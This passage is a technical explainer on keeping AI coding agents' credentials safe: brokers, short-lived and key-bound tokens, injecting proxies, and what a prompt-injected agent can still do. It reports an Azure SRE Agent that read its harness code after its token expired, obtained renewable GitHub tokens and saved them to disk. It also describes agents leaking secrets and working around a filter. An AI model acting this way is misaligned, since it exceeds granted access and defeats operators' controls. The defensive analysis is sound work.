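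7. The token expires. The agent can't refresh it, so another push needs another request.

Kasselman and colleagues describe the checks more broadly, as an assessment of the agent's software, its configuration and the place where it runs. The results can determine whether the agent gets a credential, which kind, and for how long. An operator could use this to enforce the choice of runtime. For example, if somebody forgets the RuntimeClass line and the sandbox starts under runc, the broker could refuse it a GitHub token. A microVM makes attestation harder because the agent's process runs on a guest kernel that a SPIRE program on the node can't inspect. The operator may have to identify the whole virtual machine instead, or run SPIRE inside it.

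Attestation identifies the program, not whose instructions it is following. An agent that has just obeyed a malicious README is still the same process in the same pod, running the same image, so it passes every check.

### What a token contains

Many tokens are JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), which are lists of named fields, or claims, with a signature. Hartman lists the claims that a service would check if it accepted CB4A's tokens directly. An invented token for reading the test's data file could look like this:

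| Claim | Example value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` (issuer) | `spiffe://example.com/broker` | the broker that signed the token |
| `sub` (subject) | `spiffe://example.com/agent/dev-42/session-7f3d` | the agent session that may use it |
| `aud` (audience) | `https://storage.example.com` | the service that should accept it |
| `scope` | `read:test-data/data.csv` | the permitted action and resource |
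| `exp` (expiry) | `1796472060` | one minute past noon UTC on 5 December 2026 |
| `jti` (token ID) | `b81e07c4` | a unique value that lets the service spot repeated use |
| `cnf` (confirmation) | a hash of the agent's public key | the key that the user of the token must hold |

Another claim, `envelope_hash`, links the token to the request that led to it. The storage service verifies the token's signature with public keys that the issuer publishes, so the two don't need to share a secret.

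The service also has to check the right claims in the token. Anthropic's *Federated cloud access* describes how Claude Tag, Anthropic's agent for Slack channels, proves its identity to a customer's systems with a signed token that lasts 10 minutes. Every customer's tokens have the same issuer, and all those meant for AWS have the same audience. If a customer's AWS role checked only the signature, issuer, audience and expiry, it would accept another customer's agent. Anthropic therefore requires the role to check the subject too, which contains the customer's organisation ID.

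Claude Tag's token proves only who the agent is, and the customer's system decides what the agent may do. The same goes for SPIFFE's own JWT format. According to OpenAI's *Configuring workload identity federation for SPIFFE*, that format requires only a subject, an audience and an expiry, and OpenAI also asks for an issuer and an issue time. An agent usually exchanges such an identity token for an access token, which has a scope.

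Hartman says services might accept CB4A's tokens directly in the future, if enough people adopt the design. For now, a broker has to use whatever each service already offers.

### Minting tokens with existing services

Kubernetes can supply the proof of identity. The hardened pod omits the default token, which is meant for the Kubernetes API, but an operator can add a projected token for a different audience, such as the broker, even with `automountServiceAccountToken: false`. The pod's specification sets the token's audience and lifetime, and Kubernetes delivers the token as a file and rotates it. The token's subject is the pod's service account, so sandboxes made from one template will usually share a subject, and the broker needs other claims to tell sessions apart.

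Several companies exchange projected tokens for their own credentials. OpenAI's *Configuring workload identity federation for Kubernetes* explains how to get an OpenAI token this way, which OpenAI's coding agent Codex can also use. CoreWeave's *Using Workload Identity Federation and OIDC* explains how to get temporary object-storage keys, which are close to what the test script needs.

On AWS, the broker calls AssumeRole, an operation of AWS's Security Token Service (STS). A role is a named set of permissions, and AWS returns temporary keys for it. If the broker attaches a session policy to the call, the keys permit only what the role and the session policy both allow. For example, if the role covers forty S3 buckets and the session policy allows only `s3:GetObject` on `test-data/data.csv`, the agent can read that file and nothing else in those buckets.

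For GitHub, the broker uses a GitHub App, an integration that an organisation installs on some or all of its repositories. The broker holds the app's private key and signs a request with it, and GitHub returns an installation token. The request can list the repositories and permissions the token should cover. The agent fixing the test needs to write code and open pull requests in one repository. GitHub can't limit a token to a single branch, so the agent could push to any branch that the repository's own rules leave open. Hartman notes that, in general, a broker can't scope a token more narrowly than the service's token system supports.

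An agent with tokens like these acts under its own name, but it often works for someone else, and a service may need to identify both. OAuth is the usual standard for letting a program act for a user without the user's password. Its Token Exchange extension, RFC 8693, lets a program trade one token for another. The agent would send a `subject_token` for the developer, an `actor_token` for itself, and the audience and scope it wants. The authorisation server checks both tokens and returns a new one with the developer in the `sub` claim and the agent in the `act` claim. The code host could then refuse anything the developer isn't allowed to do and still record that an agent did the work. If the server leaves out `act`, nothing in the token distinguishes the agent from the developer.

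There is no agreed way to do this for agents yet. Kasselman and colleagues also put the user in `sub`, but put the agent in `client_id`. In OpenAI's *Workload identity token exchange*, the workload is the subject and there is no parameter for an actor. Carleton leaves agents that act for users to later documents. Sweeney's *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (2026) argues that no current specification defines how to combine Token Exchange and related extensions for agents, and proposes one that does.

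### How long the tokens last

The example request in CB4A asks for a token that lasts 60 seconds. Most of the mechanisms Hartman would use can't issue one that short:

| Credential | Default | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes projected token | 1 hour | 10 minutes | the cluster administrator's limit |
| AWS keys from AssumeRole | 1 hour | 15 minutes | 12 hours, if the role allows it |
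| GitHub App installation token | 1 hour | 1 hour (fixed) | 1 hour (fixed) |
| OAuth Token Exchange | the issuer's choice | the issuer's choice | the issuer's choice |
| Claude API token | 1 hour | 60 seconds | 24 hours |

The shortest-lived Kubernetes token lasts 10 times as long as the one in Hartman's example, the shortest-lived AWS keys 15 times as long, and every GitHub token 60 times as long. The last row, from Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation*, covers the agent's connection to its model, not its access to code or data. OpenAI's tokens for the same purpose last at most an hour. OpenRouter, which gives access to many companies' models, issues tokens that last at most 15 minutes, according to its *Workload identity federation*.

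When an agent exchanges one token for another, the second can outlast the first. OpenAI and OpenRouter don't allow this. Anthropic lets the new token last up to twice the remaining life of the identity token, with a minimum of 60 seconds. If a Kubernetes token has 10 minutes left and the operator has kept the one-hour default, Anthropic's token lasts 20 minutes and OpenAI's lasts no more than 10. The gap is wider when Claude Tag connects to a customer's AWS account. It exchanges a 10-minute identity token for AWS keys, which are the more attractive target for a thief and last an hour.

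Very short lifetimes also have drawbacks. Anthropic's client libraries try to replace a token 120 seconds before it expires and report an error if they still can't do so 30 seconds before. A 60-second token is therefore due for replacement as soon as it arrives, and the client can safely rely on it for only 30 seconds. Each replacement needs a working token service, and Hartman's broker deliberately issues nothing when its policy component, vault or log is down.

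Giving a token a short life doesn't limit what it can access. By default, the tokens Anthropic issues this way give the same access as an API key for the same workspace. At OpenAI, an administrator can restrict the tokens for a particular workload, but otherwise they carry all the permissions of the underlying service account. An operator could therefore move every agent to hour-long tokens without reducing what any of them can access.

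An agent can also go on using an old API key after the change without anyone noticing, because Anthropic's client libraries look for `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY` in the environment before they try federation. The keys that Goel's agent leaked were also in the environment. Anthropic advises operators to remove the variable everywhere the workload runs, confirm which credential is in use, and then revoke the old key.

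### Tying a token to a key

Anyone who copies a bearer token can use it until it expires, even if it lasts only 60 seconds. A sender-constrained token also requires a private key that its rightful user holds. Hartman's design relies on DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession, RFC 9449) to enforce this.

The agent creates a key pair and gives the public key to the broker, which has a hash of that key placed in the token's `cnf` claim. For each request, the agent uses its private key to sign a proof containing the HTTP method, the address, the time, a unique value and a hash of the token. It sends the proof and its public key with the request. The storage service verifies the signature with the public key, then checks that the key matches the hash in the token.

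If the test script prints its token to a log, anyone who reads the log has the token but not the private key. They can't sign a proof, so the storage service rejects their request. A stolen proof is also of little use, because it covers one HTTP method and one address for a short time, and the service can reject a proof whose unique value it has already seen. The proof doesn't cover the body of the request, but Kasselman and colleagues describe an alternative, HTTP Message Signatures, that can protect the body too.

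Hartman acknowledges that an attacker who takes both the token and the private key defeats DPoP. This is a serious limitation for agents that run code, because the token and the key may both be in the sandbox with the attacker's script. Kasselman and colleagues suggest protecting keys in hardware or isolated storage where possible. This prevents an attacker from copying the key, but a hijacked agent doesn't need a copy if it can still request signatures. DPoP therefore helps most when a token leaks without the key, through a log, an error message or a careless upload.

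Services also have to support it, and many don't. GitHub's installation tokens are bearer tokens, and so are OpenAI's, even when the workload proves its identity with a certificate. The workload must present an accepted certificate again when it calls the API, but OpenAI checks the certificate and the token separately, so the token isn't tied to the certificate used to obtain it. For services without DPoP, Hartman puts a proxy in front that checks the proof and adds the real credential. Hartman doesn't require DPoP until the second of CB4A's three levels, so an operator running the minimum version can still issue tokens that work for anyone who holds them.

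### Separating the decision from the credentials

CB4A splits the broker in two. The Policy Decision Point (PDP) decides whether to approve a request and never has access to credentials. The Credential Delivery Point (CDP) can reach the vault and mint tokens, but it makes no policy decisions and acts only on approvals that the PDP has signed.

Hartman separates the PDP from the CDP so that an attacker who breaks into one doesn't gain the powers of the other. An attacker who controls the CDP can still intercept long-lived credentials as the CDP uses them, and Hartman accepts that the design can't remove this risk. An attacker who controls the PDP can't read any credentials, but can sign approvals. If that attacker has also hijacked an agent, the CDP will mint whatever the agent requests, so the attacker can reach the systems that the long-lived credentials give access to without reading the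 credentials themselves.

Hartman also says the design has the same security properties at every scale, from a laptop to a large company. That seems too strong for a laptop, where all the parts run on one machine and anyone with administrator rights can reach them.

The agent's request is called the Task Request Envelope. For opening a pull request with the fix, its main fields could look like this:

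```json
{
  "agent_svid": "spiffe://example.com/agent/dev-42/session-7f3d",
  "target": {
    "service": "github",
    "action": "pull_request.create",
    "resource": "example/orders",
    "scope": ["pull_requests:write"]
  },
  "justification": {
    "task_id": "task-118",
    "description": "Open a pull request with the fix for the failing test"
  },
  "ttl_seconds": 60
}
```

A complete envelope also has a version number, a request ID, a timestamp and a signature. GitHub would return a token that lasts an hour regardless of the requested lifetime.

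The PDP must ignore the description when it decides. It considers the agent's verified identity, whether the policy allows the requested service, action and scope, and whether the request fits the agent's past behaviour. Low-risk requests that fit past behaviour are approved automatically, which should take under 10 milliseconds according to Hartman's specification. Others go to a person, who must also confirm the riskiest ones with a security key or similar device. If nobody answers a normal approval request within five minutes, the broker refuses it.

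The PDP ignores the description because the agent writes it and may be hijacked. If persuasive text could improve the odds of approval, an attacker would write it and could try many versions. Using a language model as the judge would be worse, because the description could contain a prompt injection aimed at the model. When the description is ignored, the attacker can get approval only for requests that the policy would approve anyway. The PDP keeps the text only so that investigators can later compare what the agent claimed with what it did.

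Hartman concludes that this leaves no risk as long as implementers follow the specification. But when a request goes to a person under the specification, that person sees the justification alongside the agent's identity, the action and the scope. A hijacked agent can therefore still use the justification to influence the decisions that are too risky to automate under the policy. Hiding the justification from approvers would prevent this but give them less information. Implementers could instead show them the developer's original instruction, taken from a record the agent can't edit.

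### Where the two drafts stand

The IETF's Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) working group has adopted Kasselman and colleagues' draft, which has been called draft-ietf-wimse-aims since September 2026. Adoption means that the group has agreed to work on the subject, but it may still change the text substantially. Hartman's draft is an individual submission from March 2026 and expired on 30 September. Neither draft reports tests of a working system.

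AIMS arranges existing standards in layers, from identifiers and credentials up to authorisation and monitoring, and points out where something is missing. It defines no new protocol. *Assembly Required*, by AIMS co-author Lombardo, argues that the industry already has most of the pieces but has lacked a guide to putting them together. Lombardo's evidence is that OpenAI, Anthropic and the data company Snowflake now let workloads log in with short-lived tokens instead of static keys. This shows that the identity part works in commercial products, but it is weaker evidence for the whole framework, since OpenAI's tokens, for example, aren't bound to a key.

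Some members of the working group dispute the starting point. According to the minutes of the IETF's July 2026 meeting, most speakers supported adopting the draft, but one opposed it for mixing up definitions and another did not believe that all agents are workloads. At the IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), held in June, Yaron Sheffer supported the work but thought the draft read like a shopping list of standards and did not explain when an agent needs OAuth as well as a workload identity.

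Sheffer followed this with a written review, which Bu (2026) quotes in full in *Re: Review of draft-klrc-aiagent-auth*. Sheffer argued that workload identity suits programs that an organisation builds and runs itself, but suits agents from outside vendors much less well, because the customer may be unable to attest them or control their credentials. The coding agent in the example could be either kind. SPIRE can inspect the pod if the developer's company runs the agent in its own cluster, but if a vendor hosts it, the company has to trust the vendor to identify the calling agent, much as Claude Tag's customers trust tokens that Anthropic signs.

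Sheffer also asked for an explicit statement that the language model must not have access to the agent's credentials, and the July version includes one. This requirement is easy to meet for an agent that only calls fixed tools, because the harness can add the token to each call without including it in the messages sent to the model. But if the agent runs code, the model can write a script that prints any token in the sandbox, and it will then receive the output. In CB4A's recommended arrangement, the agent briefly holds a real token, so a coding agent can meet the requirement only if the part that holds the token is outside the sandbox where its code runs. Bu recommends this kind of separation, with tokens and signing keys behind a component that can refuse the model's requests.

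## Third view: keep every credential outside the sandbox

An attacker's script can use a 60-second token within its first second, so people who hold the third view want no credentials in the sandbox for code to leak. In their approach, called credential injection, a proxy outside the sandbox adds the credential to each approved request on its way out.

The first requirement in Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) is that untrusted code never receive a token, even briefly. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that Claude's generated code used to run in the same container as credentials, so a prompt injection could expose them just by getting the model to read its own environment. Narrower tokens would have limited the damage, but Anthropic argues that choosing a safe scope requires assumptions about what the model can't do with a limited token, and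 that these assumptions become less reliable as models improve.

Microsoft had a different problem with Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in customers' cloud systems. Microsoft engineers Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal describe it in an August 2026 account of the agent's redesign. In an early test with no attacker involved, the agent's short-lived GitHub token expired on schedule while the agent was opening a pull request. The agent could read its harness's source code, so it worked out how the harness logged in to GitHub. It then asked a researcher to complete a login and saved the new tokens to disk, including one that let it renew its access.

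### One request through an injecting proxy

*Tracekit Box* describes an open-source system that injects credentials this way. Each job runs in a Firecracker microVM with no network card and can reach the internet only through a proxy on the host machine. Before the agent starts on the failing test, the developer registers a GitHub token on the host machine under the name `GH` and binds it to one host name, `api.github.com`, and one header, `Authorization`. The system accepts only exact host names, not wildcards.

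Suppose the fix is ready on a branch and the agent's script asks GitHub to open a pull request:

1. The script reads `GH` from its environment and gets a placeholder, `tkbox_GH_` followed by 32 hexadecimal digits.
2. It puts the placeholder in the `Authorization` header and sends the request, which goes to the proxy.
3. The proxy looks up GitHub's address itself, refuses private and cloud metadata addresses, and connects to the address it has just checked. The name therefore can't lead to a different machine a moment later.
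4. The proxy finds the placeholder in the permitted header of a request to the permitted host, and replaces it with the real token.
5. GitHub opens the pull request and sends its response.
6. The proxy searches the response for the token, overwrites any copy with filler of the same length, and passes the response to the script.

If the script puts the placeholder in any other part of the request, the proxy blocks the request. The proxy also blocks the real token, in plain text or any of four common encodings, in case the script has found a copy. A script could still hide the token with another encoding. To make stray copies less likely, the system won't start a sandbox if any file in the workspace contains the token.

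Limiting replacement to one header matters because many services store what they receive and display it again. If the proxy also replaced placeholders in request bodies, a hijacked agent could post a public GitHub comment containing the placeholder, and the real token would appear in the published comment. Some products allow this anyway. Anthropic's *Credentials* describes a setting that lets an operator turn on replacement in headers, the body or both. Infisical's *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained* describes an open-source broker, Agent Vault, that replaces the placeholder wherever it appears in the request. Infisical, which sells secrets management, prefers this because the broker then doesn't need to know how each service expects to receive its key. Operators should still avoid replacement in the body for any service that publishes what users send.

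The proxy must handle many details correctly. Automated tests of *Tracekit Box* on real hardware confirmed that a test server received the real token while the sandbox had only the placeholder, and that the proxy refused a placeholder in the wrong header. Fuzzing found nine bugs, six in the proxy. The most serious bug let a script open a connection to the permitted host and send a request that named another site as its target. The proxy added the real secret, and a server that forwards requests by target could have passed it to the other site. Another bug let responses with an invalid status code through without scrubbing. The developers fixed all nine but have not yet tested the system with a capable agent trying to get a key out.

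### Why the proxy has to read encrypted traffic

HTTPS encrypts the whole request, including its headers. A proxy that only forwards encrypted traffic can see which host the script is contacting, so it can enforce a list of permitted hosts, but it can't find or replace a placeholder.

An injecting proxy must therefore decrypt requests to the bound hosts. It does this with a certificate authority (CA), which signs the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. *Tracekit Box* creates a CA for each sandbox and configures the sandbox to trust it. When the script connects to `api.github.com`, the proxy presents a certificate for that name, signed by this CA. The script encrypts its request to the proxy, which decrypts it and replaces the placeholder. The proxy then verifies GitHub's real certificate and sends the request over a second encrypted connection.

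Anyone who obtained the CA's private key could impersonate websites to programs that trust the CA. Its certificate therefore has name constraints that limit it to the bound hosts. A thief with the key could impersonate GitHub's API, but not the package registry, to that one sandbox. Vercel and Cloudflare, which also inject credentials, create a separate CA for each sandbox too. According to Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026), Cloudflare keeps the private key in a process outside the sandbox.

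By default, the proxy in *Tracekit Box* decrypts only traffic to hosts with a bound secret. A script could therefore send its placeholder to another permitted host unnoticed, but the placeholder is useless there. The operator can set the proxy to decrypt traffic to every permitted host, though this breaks programs that accept only a particular certificate.

Reading a file from an AWS storage bucket is harder because AWS clients don't send their secret key. They sign each request with it, and a signature made with a placeholder is invalid. The proxy would have to sign the request again with the real key or fetch the file itself. Cloudflare shows how an operator can do the latter with Cloudflare's storage service. The script requests an invented address, and code outside the sandbox reads the file and returns it. That code can look only in a folder named after the sandbox, so one agent can't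 read another's files.

A task may also need fewer credentials than it first seems to. In *Tracekit Box*, the agent's edits leave the microVM as a patch, which the developer reviews and applies to the repository, so the agent needs no permission to push code.

### How four companies do it

Anthropic's Managed Agents is a hosted service that runs agents for customers. Anthropic moved the harness out of the sandbox, the container where generated code runs, and the harness now calls the sandbox like any other tool. The model calls outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. Each call goes to a proxy along with a token for the session. The proxy fetches the service's credential from a vault and calls the service, so neither the harness nor the sandbox has the credential.

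Anthropic handles Git differently. It uses the repository's access token to clone the code when the sandbox starts, and connects the token to the local copy's remote, the address Git pushes to. The agent can then push without handling the token. But if the token is part of that address, as it often is when people set this up by hand, any script can print it with `git remote -v`. Anthropic says the sandbox can't reach its tokens. For that to be true of Git, something must be between the remote and GitHub, but the post doesn't describe it.

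Anthropic later added placeholders for command-line tools. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, the sandbox holds only a placeholder, and the real key is attached at the network boundary. If an operator changes a key in the vault, running sessions use the new one on their next call, without a restart. According to Anthropic's documentation, operators can limit a key to a list of up to 16 hosts, which can include wildcards. An "unrestricted" setting replaces the placeholder with the real key in requests to any host the network policy permits. If that policy allows the whole internet, a hijacked agent could send the placeholder to the attacker's server, which would receive the real key.

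Vercel, a cloud hosting company, enforces its rules in a firewall on the host, outside the microVM. Tuttle (2026) explains in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* that the firewall redirects all outgoing connections and name lookups through itself, so enforcement doesn't depend on the code using a proxy setting. It decrypts traffic only to hosts where the operator has configured injection or inspection. The injected header replaces any header of the same name that the code has set. Ubl and Arora (2026) explain in *Security boundaries in agentic architectures* that a script could otherwise substitute a different credential. For example, an attacker could supply a key to their own account at a permitted service and upload the customer's data there.

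Cloudflare has operators write the proxy's rules as short JavaScript functions. A function can look up a different key for each sandbox, and the operator can change the rules while the sandbox is running. In Cloudflare's example, a sandbox can reach GitHub and the npm package registry while it installs libraries, then loses all web access before the rest of the work begins. This would suit the agent fixing the test, because that agent needs the registry only at the start.

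Azure SRE Agent has the narrowest placeholders of the four. When a tool such as `git` asks for a credential in the usual way, it receives an opaque handle. Microsoft says each handle is valid for one tool call, one destination, one operation and one use, so a handle for pushing to one repository doesn't work for another.

Injection protects only the credentials the proxy manages. In another Microsoft incident, the agent found a password in a customer's repository. It quoted the password in its findings and saved it to memory with a note never to use it. Microsoft is now testing a filter that removes secrets from tool output before the model receives it.

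Several other sandbox products, including those from Docker, Deno and E2B, also inject credentials, but they don't all handle errors the same way. When E2B's proxy can't find a secret, for example because someone misspelled its name, it forwards the request without the header. No credential leaks, but the request body still reaches the destination, and the agent may get a confusing login error. Hartman's broker and Tracekit Box instead stop when an essential component is unavailable.

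### Proxy, mint or wrap

Hartman's broker specification, CB4A, compares injection, which it calls the proxy model, with two alternatives. In the proxy model, the broker adds the real credential to the agent's requests. In the mint model, the broker uses the real credential to obtain a short-lived token and gives the agent that token. In the wrap model, the broker gives the agent the real long-lived key and schedules its revocation.

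| | Proxy | Mint | Wrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent holds | no real credential | a short-lived token | the long-lived key, until revocation |
| Added delay | an extra network hop on every call | one request for each token | none |
| Compatible services | any | those that issue short-lived tokens | any |
| Single point of failure | yes | no | no |
| Hartman's recommended use | services that can't check DPoP | first choice | older services with no alternative |

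Wrapping is the weakest option. If revocation fails, the key remains valid indefinitely. Even if revocation succeeds, a hijacked agent could have copied the key in the first second.

Hartman prefers minting because the broker only has to issue the token. The agent then calls GitHub directly, so the broker doesn't have to relay the traffic or understand each service's requests and responses. Large cloud providers also issue short-lived tokens this way on a huge scale already. Hartman's design uses the proxy mainly for services that don't support DPoP, which checks that a caller holds the private key tied to a token.

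The difference in reliability is smaller than it appears in the table. If a minting broker goes down, agents can keep working only until their tokens expire, which would be within a minute for the 60-second tokens in Hartman's example and within an hour for GitHub's one-hour tokens. A thief could also use a stolen token for longer if it had the one-hour lifetime.

Cloudflare prefers the proxy partly because many services can't exchange an identity token for a short-lived one. To mint tokens for those services, a platform has to build the exchange itself, whereas a proxy can add an ordinary API key. Placeholders also address part of Hartman's complaint about formats, since a proxy can replace a string in a header without interpreting the rest of the request.

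Vercel and Cloudflare already control the network around their customers' sandboxes, so adding a proxy is relatively easy for them and makes their products more attractive. Hartman is writing for organisations that may run agents in many places and would have to route all that traffic through their own proxy. But whoever operates it, a proxy has an advantage for agents that run code, because the model can't print a token that isn't in the sandbox.

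### When the proxy becomes a confused deputy

An injecting proxy has authority that the code lacks, so it can become a confused deputy, like the compiler that overwrote the billing file. Ubl and Arora accept this. A script can't copy the secret and use it elsewhere, but it can make any call the proxy will authenticate while the sandbox is running. If the agent fixing the test asked GitHub to delete a branch, a proxy that checked only the host would add the token to that request too.

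Operators can reduce this risk by writing narrower rules. Tuttle says Vercel's firewall can match a request's path, method, query and headers before it adds a credential. For the pull request, the operator could permit only `POST` requests to `/repos/example/orders/pulls`. But this takes extra work, and the published examples don't show it. Tuttle's sample policy adds the key to every request to its host, as does Cloudflare's sample for GitHub.

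Path rules also fail when one address handles many operations. GitHub's GraphQL interface uses the same path for every operation, and the request body specifies which one to run. A Git push also names its branch in the body. A proxy that could read these formats might enforce stricter rules than the service does, such as allowing pushes to only one branch, which GitHub's tokens can't do. Cloudflare considers the ability to add such rules a main advantage of proxies. However, somebody has to write and maintain the code for each service, so Hartman's complaint about formats applies here too.

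Microsoft's single-use handles prevent a script from using permission for one push to make a different push. They don't stop a hijacked agent from starting a new tool call and getting a new handle. Microsoft therefore has separate rules for production, where reads run without approval, a person must approve every change, and deletions are blocked. It is developing a way to allow low-risk changes automatically, based on the operation, its target and the evidence for it.

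The deputy can also act for a user who lacks permission. If a team shares an agent that has administrator access, a member with read-only access could ask it to restart a server. Microsoft's answer is to use the caller's role to decide, before the model starts work, which tools, memory and credentials are available. The environment can narrow the caller's authority, and the agent can never widen it. Ubl and Arora similarly recommend giving an agent that handles one customer's support request a tool that can look up only that customer, because a prompt injection could change a customer number that the model supplies.

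Short-lived tokens have much the same weakness, since a hijacked agent can misuse its own token as easily as it can misuse a proxy. A proxy adds another danger because operators may put a powerful, long-lived key behind it because it seems safe there. GitHub will accept any request that key permits, so the proxy's rules become the only limit on the agent. Tuttle therefore advises giving injected credentials as little access as possible too.

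### The LiteLLM compromise

A proxy that holds keys for many agents and services is an attractive target. Hartman cites the compromise of LiteLLM, a gateway to many model providers, as a warning against concentrating credentials. LiteLLM's reports support part of that argument, but they also show that the attack was not a break-in at a gateway.

According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), two malicious versions of its Python package, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC on 24 March 2026, until the package registry PyPI quarantined them. LiteLLM believes the compromise began with Trivy, a security scanner it used in its build process. LiteLLM's *security townhall updates* (2026) reports that a manual check of the last 20 versions found no sign of compromise, and that an outside firm reviewed the work.

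The stealer took SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and other credentials from any machine that ran a malicious version, whether a developer's laptop or a gateway server. Customers who ran the gateway from LiteLLM's official Docker image were not affected, because the image pinned its dependencies to specific versions. But a gateway that had installed a malicious version could have lost keys for dozens of providers at once.

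Hartman's damage estimates also need care because they cover the attackers' whole campaign, and LiteLLM may account for only part of the total. The UAE Cyber Security Council (2026) attributes the LiteLLM attack to a group called TeamPCP and says the attack probably followed an earlier compromise of Trivy.

For the agent fixing the test, the incident supports keeping credentials out of the sandbox. If the agent had installed one of those versions as a missing library, the stealer would have found only placeholders in an injecting sandbox, rather than real credentials in the environment. But if the proxy itself had used the package, the stealer could have taken the keys of every agent the proxy served.

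A minting broker has the same weakness, so in either design the operator has to protect the broker better than the sandboxes. LiteLLM's Docker image shows the value of pinning dependency versions. Infisical advises keeping the broker off the public internet, where anyone who found it could try to send authenticated requests through it. It also advises running the broker on a separate machine from the agent, since a kernel exploit could otherwise expose the broker's keys to the agent's code. Vercel and Cloudflare run the proxy on the same machine as the sandbox, but they confine the code in a microVM instead of an ordinary container.

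### Delay and shared accounts

The proxy handles every authenticated request, and an agent may make hundreds in a row. If a distant proxy added 50 milliseconds to each of 300 requests, the agent would finish 15 seconds later. Infisical therefore recommends placing the broker close to the agent. Cloudflare runs its proxy on the same machine as the sandbox and describes the extra delay as extremely small, but gives no measurements. Tracekit Box's developers haven't measured their proxy's speed.

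Moving the harness out of the sandbox is a separate change that can save time. Anthropic used to start a container before the model could begin any session, and now starts one only when the model needs it. The median wait for the first part of a response fell by about 60%, and the 95th-percentile wait fell by more than 90%.

When agents share a key behind the proxy, GitHub can't tell them apart, so it can't give them different permissions or block just one of them. The proxy can still record which agent made each request if it identifies the sandbox the request came from, and that record may be enough for an investigation. Cloudflare's option of a separate key for each sandbox lets GitHub treat each agent separately, although somebody then has to create and replace all those keys.

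### Fetching a short-lived token for each call

Those separate keys can be short-lived tokens that the proxy obtains when it needs them. This combines the second and third views. When the agent fixing the test runs `git push`, Git receives a handle. The proxy checks that the handle is valid for this call and this repository. It then asks GitHub for an installation token limited to that repository, puts the token in the header and forwards the request, so the agent's code never has the token.

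For the data file, the proxy could obtain temporary AWS keys that allow access only to that file, and use them to sign the script's request. The minimum lifetimes that AWS and GitHub set matter less when the credentials stay outside the sandbox. If someone finds a credential in the proxy's memory or logs, a short lifetime still limits how long they can use it.

Microsoft describes this arrangement in Azure SRE Agent, where the proxy injects a short-lived credential after checking the handle. Vercel lets customers build something similar. Tuttle explains that Vercel's firewall can forward selected requests to a customer-run proxy, along with a signed token identifying the team, project and sandbox. The proxy can exchange that identity for a narrow credential, so the target service can receive a different credential for each sandbox.

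The combination doesn't eliminate long-lived secrets, since the broker still needs the GitHub App's private key. Using a new token each time also requires an extra request to GitHub for every call. The proxy could reuse a token for several calls, but an attacker who broke into the proxy would then be more likely to find a valid token.

Operators should also check what enters the sandbox. Microsoft's *security overview* for Azure SRE Agent says that a separate identity service issues a short-lived token to each tool process in the sandbox. Later it says that tool code never handles tokens. The two statements are consistent if the first token is only an opaque handle, but the document doesn't say so. An operator can test whether a token works outside the sandbox by running a script inside it to print the sandbox's environment variables and credential files, then trying any token found there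 from another machine.

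## What a hijacked agent can still do under each arrangement

Suppose the agent has run the failing test and is searching the repository for the cause when it opens a file that an attacker wrote. It follows the instructions in the file, and from then on it runs the attacker's scripts. What those scripts can do depends on how the operator set up the sandbox. Four arrangements cover most of the choices:

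- Ordinary container, static keys. The code runs under runc. Its environment holds the developer's personal GitHub key, which works for all the developer's repositories, and an AWS key that covers forty storage buckets.
- Hardened runtime, static keys. The keys are the same, but the pod uses gVisor and has no Kubernetes token.
- Hardened runtime, minted tokens. A broker gives the agent a one-hour GitHub token for one repository and 15-minute AWS keys for one data file.
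- Hardened runtime, proxy and closed egress. The sandbox holds only placeholders and can reach only a proxy. The proxy lets it download packages, read the data file, push to one branch and open a pull request.

All but the last leave outbound traffic open, as Kubernetes does by default.

| | Can read | Can change | Can send out | Can reuse later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container, static keys | all the developer's repositories and forty buckets; with a kernel exploit, the host and its other containers | anything the keys can write to; with a kernel exploit, the host | everything it reads, and the keys, to any address | the keys, until someone revokes them |
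| Hardened runtime, static keys | all the developer's repositories and forty buckets | anything the keys can write to | everything it reads, and the keys, to any address | the keys, until someone revokes them |
| Hardened runtime, minted tokens | one repository and one data file | any unprotected branch of that repository | everything it reads, and the tokens, to any address | the GitHub token for up to an hour, the AWS keys for up to 15 minutes |
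| Hardened runtime, proxy and closed egress | one repository and one data file | one branch and its pull request | whatever fits in a permitted request | no credentials |

The hardened runtime changes little by itself, because the script can take the keys without a kernel exploit. The minted tokens help much more, mostly because their scope is narrow. If the broker had issued a one-hour token for all the developer's repositories, the attacker could probably have copied them all within the hour.

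The proxy doesn't hide the data that the task requires. A script could copy the data file into the pull request's description, where anyone could read it if the repository is public. The attacker could also submit a fix that passes the test but adds a security flaw. Podala Narasimha lists subtly harmful pull requests among the remaining risks and says the control for them is review quality, not infrastructure.

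The new branch is also dangerous because many teams have a build system that automatically runs the tests on each branch, including any the attacker has changed. Goel warns that these workflows often run with broader privileges than the agent's sandbox, including production credentials and permission to deploy. An operator who has kept credentials out of the sandbox should therefore also check which credentials and permissions the build system gives to code from an agent's branch.

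### Evidence for the comparison

No published experiment compares all four arrangements. Goel's May 2026 experiment tested simpler defences on a GPT-5.1 agent that could read and write files, run shell commands, make web requests and start a pipeline (an automated build or deployment job). The agent went through each of four scenarios ten times without a defence and ten times with one, 80 runs in all. A run counted as unsafe if the agent went beyond its task, for example by reading a secret or sending data out.

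| Scenario | Defence | Unsafe runs, before and after | Completed tasks, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent uses the shell when file tools would do | a list of permitted tools | 4 → 0 | 7 → 6 |
| A repository file contains planted instructions | a content filter | 9 → 5 | 10 → 10 |
| The environment contains secrets | removing the secrets | 10 → 0 | 10 → 10 |
| A pipeline script sends secrets out | a policy check | 10 → 0 | 10 → 10 |

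The filter was the only defence that relied on recognising hostile text, and it did worst. It also added 3,219 seconds of running time, because the agent kept trying to get around the filtered content. The policy check saved 208 seconds by reducing exploratory tool calls.

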